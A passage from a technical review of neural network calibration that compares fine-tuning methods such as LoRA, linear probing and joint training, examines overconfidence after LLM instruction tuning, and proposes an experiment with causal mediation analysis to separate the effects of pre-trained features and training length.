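| Joint training, Wikipedia | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

The ECE was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons on unfamiliar text and 17 of 21 on familiar text. The four exceptions on familiar text were all on SWAG. As in Desai and Durrett's tests, ECE values near 1 per cent on SNLI and MNLI may be due to chance.

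Better accuracy cannot explain most of these gains. LoRA was about two points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both SNLI and MNLI, but its ECE was roughly half as high. By contrast, when pre-trained networks were compared with networks trained from scratch, the better calibrated network was usually also more accurate.

The largest improvement was on TwitterPPDB, where joint training on Wikipedia cut the ECE from 10.09 to 1.27 per cent at almost the same accuracy (86.2 per cent before, 86.5 after). This figure probably overstates the benefit of joint training. He, Chen and Zhu chose its settings using validation data from the unfamiliar datasets, whereas they chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by accuracy on familiar data. Joint training also included a penalty on the size of the features, which they note works much like temperature scaling. They did not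 apply temperature scaling to any of the methods, so part of the gain could come from this scaling effect.

### Preserved features or less training?

These experiments support the representation explanation more strongly than most earlier ones. All the networks started from the same pre-trained weights and made the same number of passes over the data, and those that stayed closer to their original features were mostly better calibrated. When He, Chen and Zhu gave the hidden-word task more weight in joint training, the features moved closer to their pre-trained values and the ECE fell, until performance on the classification task began to decline.

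However, each of these methods also limits how far the weights, and therefore the logits, can move, so it may work in the same way as shorter training. This is clearest for decay towards the pre-trained weights, the kind of penalty that matched early stopping in the single-weight calculation. A network held close to its starting point will usually fit the training labels less closely, even after the same number of passes. He, Chen and Zhu do not report training losses, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from a looser fit.

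LoRA raised the ECE on SWAG from 1.38 to 5.12 per cent but lowered it on HellaSWAG from 8.80 to 4.38 per cent. A general drop in confidence could explain both changes, but it does not easily explain why adapters had a higher ECE on both datasets.

Two versions of joint training show that good features are not enough for calibration. Both versions' features clearly separated the Wikipedia passages from the other texts, but the version trained only on target text remained much more confident about those passages than the other. Its last layer evidently did not use the separation. The same gap in confidence appeared on BookCorpus, a collection of books that neither version had used in fine-tuning.

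Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, test more directly whether frozen weights protect calibration. They compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa on several text classification tasks and found that LoRA had no consistent advantage. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, LoRA halved the ECE from 7.2 to 3.6 per cent. On the film reviews of SST-2, its ECE was higher, at 4.6 per cent against 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

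They also trained several versions of LoRA for longer on SST-2 and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Calibration worsened in every version, even while task performance was still improving. The pre-trained weights did not change in these runs, so the loss of calibration must have come from the added weights or the last layer.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \alpha AB,$$

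where $A$ and $B$ are the thin matrices that training adjusts and $\alpha$ is a fixed number. The stored weights stay the same, but the features do not, because each layer now computes its output from $W'$. LoRA is therefore a restriction on how the features may change, and tighter restrictions can be tested on top of it.

In an experiment where a second network produced the thin matrices, Trojan and Gebala tested the effect of holding $A$ at random values. When the second network was a small transformer, fixing $A$ lowered the ECE from 11.9 to 10.0 per cent on CoLA and from 4.0 to 2.8 per cent on SST-2, but also somewhat reduced task performance. With a simpler network, fixing $A$ made both calibration and performance worse. All of these runs preserved the pre-trained weights equally well, so the differences came from how much freedom the additional weights had and how training used it.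 Chen and colleagues' earlier tests with adapters of different widths suggest the same.

### Why freezing the features is not a clean test

One way to preserve the features is linear probing, which freezes them and trains only a new last layer. But this layer is a linear classifier, and its weights can grow without limit if it classifies every training example correctly.

With few training examples, this is almost certain to happen. A linear layer with an offset can fit any two-class labelling of up to $d+1$ examples with $d$ features, unless the examples lie in special positions. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 768 features, so its last layer can fit 769 texts even if their labels are random. Long training would then push the model's confidence on those texts towards 1, however good the features are.

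With a large dataset, by contrast, good calibration with frozen features doesn't prove that the features caused it. SNLI has about 549,000 training examples, far too many for a linear probe with a few thousand adjustable numbers to memorise. The probe can hardly overfit, so it should be fairly well calibrated on similar text even if the features are useless.

Freezing does have a clear effect on accuracy under distribution shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten image datasets with shifted test data:

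| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

They explain the result with a simple network that predicts a number. The input $x$ passes through a feature matrix $B$ and then a last layer $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the features is

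$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

For any direction $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, $Xu = 0$, so the gradient doesn't change how the network processes $u$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of other inputs as they were. The last layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

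Kumar and colleagues prove for their simple network that stopping early does not avoid this distortion. In their experiments, too, fine-tuning did not reach linear probing's accuracy on shifted data at any point in training, provided the pre-trained features were good and the shift was large. This is evidence against the objection that preserving features is just another way of training less, because it can improve accuracy in ways that shorter training cannot, though these results cover only accuracy.

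Their results concern accuracy, but they also bear on calibration. Under shift, accuracy fell by 26 points in the fully fine-tuned network and by 17 in the linearly probed one. If average confidence fell by the same amount in both, overconfidence would increase by nine points more in the fully fine-tuned network. Confidence would have to be measured to check that assumption.

Kumar and colleagues also combined the two methods by training the last layer first and then fine-tuning all the layers. Because the last layer already fits when fine-tuning starts, the features change 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was one percentage point higher on familiar data and ten points higher on shifted data.

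But protecting the features in this way can harm calibration. According to *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024), the first stage leaves the last layer with large weights, which reduce how much the second stage distorts the features. This is probably because large weights turn a small change in the features into a large change in the logits, so the features don't have to change much. The large weights can also make the network overconfident. Dividing them and the offsets by a number $T$ after training is identical to temperature scaling, which corrects the confidence without changing the features.

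### Layer similarity in medical image networks

Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, looked inside trained networks for properties that go along with good calibration. They trained residual networks of three sizes on retinal scans, tissue samples and chest x-rays, starting from random weights, from ImageNet weights, or from ImageNet weights with the additional task of recognising how far the image had been rotated.

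All the networks trained for 300 epochs, so this is one of the few comparisons with the same number of passes over the training data. ImageNet pre-training clearly improved accuracy, but its effect on ECE was mixed. On the retinal scans, the networks trained from scratch were sometimes the best calibrated, though much less accurate. The pre-trained networks generally had better Brier scores, which also reflect refinement.

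This result fits the optimisation explanation, but the learning rates were not equal. The pre-trained networks trained only their new output layers for the first 30 epochs, then all their weights for the remaining 270 at a tenth of the scratch networks' learning rate. For most of their weights, the number of epochs multiplied by the learning rate was therefore about 11 times smaller, yet they had no consistent advantage in ECE. The scratch networks were also much less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training length.

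The rotation task improved calibration over ordinary fine-tuning, with similar or better accuracy. To find out why, Sambyal and colleagues measured how similar the features of different layers in the same network were, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average similarities for the largest network on retinal scans:

| Training images | ImageNet weights | ImageNet weights and rotation task |
|---|---|---|
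| 500 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The difference in similarity and the advantage in calibration both grew with the number of images. Both differences were small on the tissue samples. Sambyal and colleagues suggest that similar layers contain redundant features, which act as a form of regularisation.

This correlation does not show that similar layers cause good calibration. The rotation task may have changed the similarity and the confidence separately, for instance by keeping the network from fitting its labels as closely. The spread of the weights, which they also measured, had no simple relationship with calibration error. On 10,000 retinal scans, the scratch network had the widest spread and the lowest error, while the ordinary pre-trained network had the narrowest spread and a high error. Those two results alone would suggest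 that a wider spread goes with better calibration, but the network with the rotation task had a fairly narrow spread and a low error.

The measurements also compare layers with each other, not with their pre-trained versions, so they do not show how much of the pre-training survived. The network was not pre-trained to recognise rotations, so this task resembles the hidden-word task in RoBERTa's joint training only in being a second task that needs no labels. Such a task can evidently improve calibration without rehearsing what the network learned in pre-training, and some of RoBERTa's gain may arise in the same way.

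### Using a pre-trained model to calibrate a tuned one

After pre-training, large language models are usually trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured how this affects calibration on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The pre-trained models were fairly well calibrated, but their tuned versions were overconfident.

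For Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, the ECE was 14.9 per cent after training on example answers and rose to 25.1 per cent after further training on preferences. It was 25.2 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. The later stages do not minimise cross-entropy on the correct answers, so repeated training on the same labels does not fully explain the damage to calibration.

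Luo and colleagues then corrected the tuned model by choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's. This requires questions but no correct answers. They left out questions on which the two models disagree, because the pre-trained model gives the tuned model's answer a low probability on these questions even though the tuned model is more often right. With two options, the best match for such a question would be an infinite temperature, since any finite one leaves the tuned model's answer above 0.5.

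The table gives the average ECE in per cent over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

| Model | Uncorrected | Matched to the pre-trained model | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

Rescaling the logits by a single number per subject removed between about 40 and 64 per cent of the measured error. Chance probably accounts for part of the rest, since some subjects have only about 100 test questions. Much of the damage from tuning must have been in the scale of the logits, and repairing it did not require restoring any features.

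The correction even worked across unrelated models. With the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as a reference, the ECE of GPT-4o on medical questions fell from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent. GPT-4o does not share Gemma's features, so the match can only have given it a more suitable overall level of confidence. Features may still help make the pre-trained models well calibrated in the first place, and none of these tests included a model without pre-training.

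### Confidence stated in words

A language model can also state its confidence in words or as a number. This statement is part of the text it generates and may differ from the probability it assigns to the answer. Larger logits do not automatically raise the stated confidence from, say, 80 to 95 per cent.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested whether a gentler learning rate preserves this kind of calibration. They show that the damage one update can do to old abilities has an upper limit, which for small steps is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets the learning rate to

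$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss at update $i$ and $\kappa$ a constant. The model takes small steps while the new material is still hard for it and larger ones later.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. They then asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Changes are in points, relative to the model before fine-tuning:

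| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Penalty for leaving the pre-trained weights | 83.5% | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

LoRA and the penalty, which had mostly lowered RoBERTa's ECE, made almost no difference to the Brier score. The score rose less with FINCH, which also kept the model's average performance on four general tests practically unchanged. But the Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if its stated confidence stays the same. For a model that always states the same confidence, a fall of one point in accuracy raises the score by at most one point. On this rough calculation, lost accuracy could account for nearly all of the increase after ordinary fine-tuning, but less than a third of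 the increase with FINCH. FINCH's advantage may therefore come mostly from preserving correct answers, while the model's stated confidence still became less reliable.

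## Which experiment would separate the explanations?

No published study of classifiers seems to vary starting weights and training length together and measure calibration for every combination. Chen and colleagues varied both, but in separate tests. The closest to a combined test is *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, which tracked the calibration of energy-predicting networks epoch by epoch from random and from pre-trained weights. With random starting weights, the calibration error on shifted data fell and then rose. With pre-trained weights, it was lowest near the beginning of fine-tuning and then rose, as if those networks had skipped the first part of the curve. But the pre-trained networks trained at a tenth of the learning rate, and the study included no networks with well-scaled weights but no learned features.

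Without such an experiment, we could credit the learned features too soon. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* compares a convolutional network trained from scratch with four pre-trained networks whose features stayed frozen. The network trained from scratch had the highest ECE on two of three image datasets, and the paper suggests that a lack of transferred features may be the reason. But the networks also differed in architecture and in how many of their weights were trained on the target data. On the third dataset, the network trained from scratch was about as well calibrated as the best pre-trained ones.

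### The design

A good place to start is the 2019 experiment's Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the gap in calibration was largest. The new experiment would use five kinds of starting weights:

| Starting weights | Scale set by pre-training | Statistics of photographs | Features that separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | No | No |
| Redrawn with each pre-trained layer's mean and variance | Yes | No | No |
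| Pre-trained on noise with random labels | Yes | No | No |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with random labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with true labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every network gets a new last layer with all its weights and offsets at zero, so no group starts out more confident than another.

The experiment trains networks from each kind of starting weights for 10, 30, 100 and 300 passes over the target data, which include the two lengths from the 2019 experiment. Each length needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, as in the tests of pre-training length by Minderer and colleagues. A network at pass 30 of a 100-pass run still has a high learning rate, and Mukhoti and colleagues found that overconfidence set in only after the rate dropped. That network could therefore be better calibrated than one that had completed a 30-pass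 schedule.

Checkpoints are still worth saving because they allow later comparisons at equal training loss or accuracy. Storing the logits for the training, validation and test images after each pass is enough, since every measure of calibration can be calculated from them.

The researchers train all groups at the same learning rates, for instance 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.01 in some of their tests with wrong labels, so a pre-trained network does not have to train at 0.001. The researchers should report results for every rate, because choosing the best rate for each group could again leave the groups with different rates.

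The learning rate may also affect calibration through the curvature of the loss. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that calibration error and curvature rise together during training, peak at about the same time and then fall. In the earlier single-weight example, each update multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The weight moves further away at every update if $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$. Deep networks often train near this limit, called the edge of stability, so the learning rate influences how large the curvature becomes.

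The optimiser also has to be the same. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* found that the Muon optimiser gave an ECE near zero on the training data but severe overconfidence on the test data. Batch size, weight decay and data augmentation should be equal too, and running every combination with and without dropout would show how much dropout matters.

With five seeds for each combination, the design needs 300 runs, or 600 with the dropout comparison. The 300 runs total 33,000 passes over CIFAR-100, the same number as 330 of the original scratch runs. This is feasible for such a small network, although pre-training requires additional compute.

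*Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence* already applies this kind of equal treatment in medical imaging, using the same data splits, seeds and training settings for randomly initialised and pre-trained networks. The pre-trained network was only slightly better at telling two conditions apart, with an AUC of 0.938 against 0.924, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The comparison did not measure calibration.

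### Why equal training length is not enough

Even with the same number of passes and the same learning rate, one network may fit its training labels much more closely than the other. For example, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a pre-trained language model, on questions from OBQA, a question-answering dataset. The questions were either consistent with what the model had already learned or new to it. On the familiar questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates while confidence kept rising. On the new ones, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same pace, so the gap between them stayed small.

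Prior knowledge can therefore make a model overconfident sooner, which may hide a benefit of its features. Matching the networks on something other than training length removes this problem but brings in others:

| Held equal | What can still differ | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and learning rate | Fit to the training labels | Against pre-training late in training, because the faster network is further along |
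| Training loss | Passes, test accuracy | Towards pre-training if the question is about confidence alone, because fewer mistakes also lower ECE |
| Test accuracy | Passes, training loss | Towards pre-training, because the scratch network has to train longer to catch up |
| Generalisation gap | Training and test accuracy, as long as both shift equally | Against pre-training, because narrowing the gap is one way in which features can help |

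Two networks can have almost the same training loss but different confidence on the training data. With two classes and scores that all have the same size, as in the earlier example, a network that classifies every training example correctly with a confidence of 0.90 has a loss of about 0.105. One that gets 2 per cent of them wrong and has a confidence of 0.98 has a loss of about 0.098. If both are right on 90 per cent of the test examples, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second has an ECE of 0.08. It is therefore better to match training accuracy as well as training loss, and to measure both without dropout or augmentation.

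Networks with equal test accuracy can differ greatly in how much they overfit. In the tests by Carrell and colleagues, ECE stayed at or below 5 per cent over a wide range of test errors for the network trained on fresh images, but rose with test error for networks trained on repeated images. None of these networks was pre-trained, so a lower ECE at equal accuracy does not by itself indicate better pre-trained features.

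Matching networks on the generalisation gap can remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect. If average test confidence equals training accuracy, networks with equal gaps are equally overconfident whatever their starting weights. A difference in calibration after matching would be strong evidence of a separate effect on confidence, but finding no difference would not show that the learned features don't help.

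*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* offers a useful model for the comparison. It calculated each network's effective robustness $\rho$ after every epoch:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}})$$

The function $\beta$ came from a line fitted to the results of many ordinary networks. In networks pre-trained on ImageNet, effective robustness grew during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, peaked partway through and then gradually disappeared. Comparing only the finished networks would not have shown the effect.

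The same method could work for calibration. Researchers would use the scratch networks' checkpoints to fit a model that predicts ECE from training loss, training accuracy and test accuracy, then check whether pre-trained networks have lower ECE than it predicts. This only works where the two groups overlap on those three measures, and a scratch network may never reach the accuracy that a pre-trained one has after ten passes.

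### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gives the following ECEs, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented:

| | Long training | Short training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10 | 6 |
| Pre-trained weights | 8 | 3 |

The usual comparison is between a scratch network after long training and a pre-trained one after short training. Pre-training then seems to lower the ECE by 7 points, from 10 to 3. How much of this comes from the starting weights depends on which change comes first:

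| Order of the changes | Due to starting weights | Due to training length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights first | 10 → 8, or 2 points | 8 → 3, or 5 points |
| Training length first | 6 → 3, or 3 points | 10 → 6, or 4 points |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because pre-training lowers the ECE by 3 points when training is short but by only 2 when it is long. The extra point is the interaction:

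$$(6-3) - (10-8) = 1$$

In causal mediation analysis, a set of methods common in epidemiology, the starting weights would be called the treatment and the ECE the outcome. Training length would be the mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The starting weights affect training length because pre-trained networks learn faster, so researchers stop training them sooner.

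The direct effect is the change in ECE from switching the starting weights while training length stays the same. The indirect, or mediated, effect is the change from shortening the training while the starting weights stay the same. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a pure and a total version of each, depending on the value at which the other variable is held. In the example, the pure direct effect is 2, the total direct effect is 3, the pure indirect effect is 4 and the total indirect effect is 5. The full change in ECE is the pure effect of one kind plus the total effect of the other, so it is 7 whether calculated as 2 + 5 or 3 + 4.

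The interaction can also be kept separate. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that divides the total effect into four parts. With long training as the reference level, they are:

- a controlled direct effect of 2 points, from changing the weights at long training;
- a pure indirect effect of 4 points, from shortening the training of a scratch network;
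- a mediated interaction of 1 point, because pre-training leads to shorter training and also makes shorter training more beneficial;
- a reference interaction of 0, because scratch networks already train for the reference length.

With short training as the reference, the direct effect is 3 and the reference interaction is −1. The other two parts don't change, and the total is still 7. A paper that reports such a split therefore has to state its reference length, and it should preferably include all four ECEs.

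Interactions can be much larger than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein, where neither the drug nor the activated protein fights the disease without the other. Similarly, if the ECE were 3 for a pre-trained network after short training and 10 in the other three combinations, neither change alone would help. The whole 7-point improvement would come from the interaction, so it would make no sense to ask what share comes from the features. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that this component can be informative, although analysts often treat it as a nuisance.

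Even a direct effect does not establish the representation explanation, because it includes everything the starting weights change at a given training length. For instance, the pre-trained network may have a lower ECE only because it makes fewer mistakes. Better features could reduce its mistakes without making it better at giving lower confidence to the predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

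Training length is also a proxy for the changes that cause overconfidence. Xie and colleagues propose separating the two by penalising the network, during later training, for moving away from an early checkpoint's predictions and from probabilities derived from its features. Adding this penalty to the 100-pass runs trained from scratch would test whether long training still harms calibration when confidence cannot grow freely.

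### What the possible results would support

The main comparisons could turn out as follows:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained networks have lower ECE at equal training length, and also when training loss and test accuracy are equal | Learned features make confidence more reliable |
| They have lower ECE at equal training loss, but the difference disappears at equal test accuracy | Learned features help by preventing mistakes |
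| They have lower ECE only if they stop earlier, and all groups have the same ECE at equal training loss | The optimisation explanation |
| Redrawn weights give the same ECE as pre-trained weights | A better-scaled start |
| Pre-training on random labels works as well as pre-training on true labels, but redrawn weights do not | Image statistics or another effect of pre-training that does not require class features |
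| The gap between 10 and 100 passes nearly disappears once learning rate and dropout are equal | Different regularisation in the 2019 experiment |
| Pre-trained networks have lower ECE only after short training | An interaction between features and training length |

Temperature scaling is a further check. If it removes the difference in calibration, we still would not know the cause, because longer training and different starting weights can both change the scale of the logits.

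If a difference in calibration remains after temperature scaling, one number per network cannot correct it. Pre-trained features could explain the remaining difference, but so could long training, which can damage the features themselves, as the class-average predictions of Xie and colleagues suggest. Separating these explanations would require repeating the comparison at equal training length and equal training loss.

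The remaining difference might also be a simple distortion of the confidence scale that a more flexible correction could remove. Hekler and colleagues found that more complex recalibration methods worked best on ImageNet, while temperature scaling and a variant of it were the most reliable on medical images. A method such as isotonic regression, which maps each confidence through a fitted curve that never falls, would therefore be worth trying. If a gap remains, the confidence scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

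### Measuring a difference of a few points

An experiment with one run per combination could easily miss the interaction in the worked example. Suppose ECE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five independent runs per combination, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the effect of the starting weights at one training length and about 0.9 points for the interaction. A 2-point direct effect would be fairly clear, but a 1-point interaction would not. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.5 points takes 16 runs per combination.

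The experiment also needs several pre-training seeds, because fine-tuning one pre-trained network five times doesn't show how much pre-trained networks vary. In the atomistic study, each of the ten fine-tuned networks started from its own pre-trained network, and the researchers repeated the procedure on five data splits. Repeating it was useful because a single arrangement of atoms in one split made one of the error estimates very uncertain.

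The experiment should measure calibration at many points in training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the calibration of language models can change considerably after one epoch of fine-tuning. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) tracked an image network every tenth epoch for 250 epochs with four seeds, which is a reasonable minimum for long runs. A ten-epoch run needs measurements at least once per epoch.

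All groups should be tested on the same images with the same bins, but ECE will still be biased. If a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of 0.9 on every image, 10,000 test images split evenly into 15 bins give an ECE of about 0.9 points by chance. With 150 images in ten bins, it is about 6 points, twice the ECE of the best network in the worked example. Researchers can estimate this chance level for any network by simulating outcomes from its confidences, so that a prediction with a confidence of 0.8 counts as correct 80 per cent of the time, and recalculating the ECE. A measured ECE close to that level is not evidence of miscalibration.

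Along with the ECE, researchers should report average confidence minus accuracy, and the Brier score and cross-entropy loss, which need no bins. Splitting each of these two losses into calibration error and refinement error would show which kind of error pre-training lowers.

Confidence on wrong predictions is most informative when two networks have the same accuracy and the same average confidence. The network with lower confidence on its mistakes must then have higher confidence on its correct predictions, so its confidence better distinguishes correct predictions from mistakes. The strongest version of the representation explanation predicts this kind of benefit.

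The experiment needs separate held-out sets for choosing the stopping point and for fitting the temperature, and neither may overlap with the test set. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test ECE would make every group look better calibrated than it is, especially one whose ECE fluctuates a lot. *Confident in a Confidence Score* advises tuning early-stopping settings such as patience (the number of epochs training continues without improvement) because they affect the calibration of the final model. All groups should use the same stopping rule, and the results at fixed training lengths will show how much the comparison depends on that rule.

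Tests under distribution shift should include data that are easier than the training data as well as data that are harder. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a difficult set of sentiment examples, its accuracy was 78.6 per cent and its ECE was 17.1. On Amazon reviews, which were easier, accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent and ECE fell to 12.5. A shift can therefore improve calibration by making the task easier, and a pre-trained network may have an advantage under shift only because more of the test examples are easy for it.

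The experiment should fit the temperature on familiar data, since labels for the shifted data are usually unavailable. For RoBERTa trained on MNLI, fitting the temperature on MNLI removed most of the ECE on that dataset. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on shortcuts, the ECE fell only from 39.7 to 26.7 per cent. On ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool language models, it fell from 61.1 to 45.6 per cent. So two groups that are equally well calibrated on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling could still differ widely in calibration on distorted images.

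Some inputs have no correct class, so only confidence can be compared. RoBERTa trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 96 per cent on strings of random words, and 88 per cent after temperature scaling. Testing all five groups on images of noise would show whether pre-training on photographs prevents this kind of overconfidence. The group pre-trained on noise would need a different test, such as photographs of unfamiliar objects, because it has already learned to give low confidence on noise.
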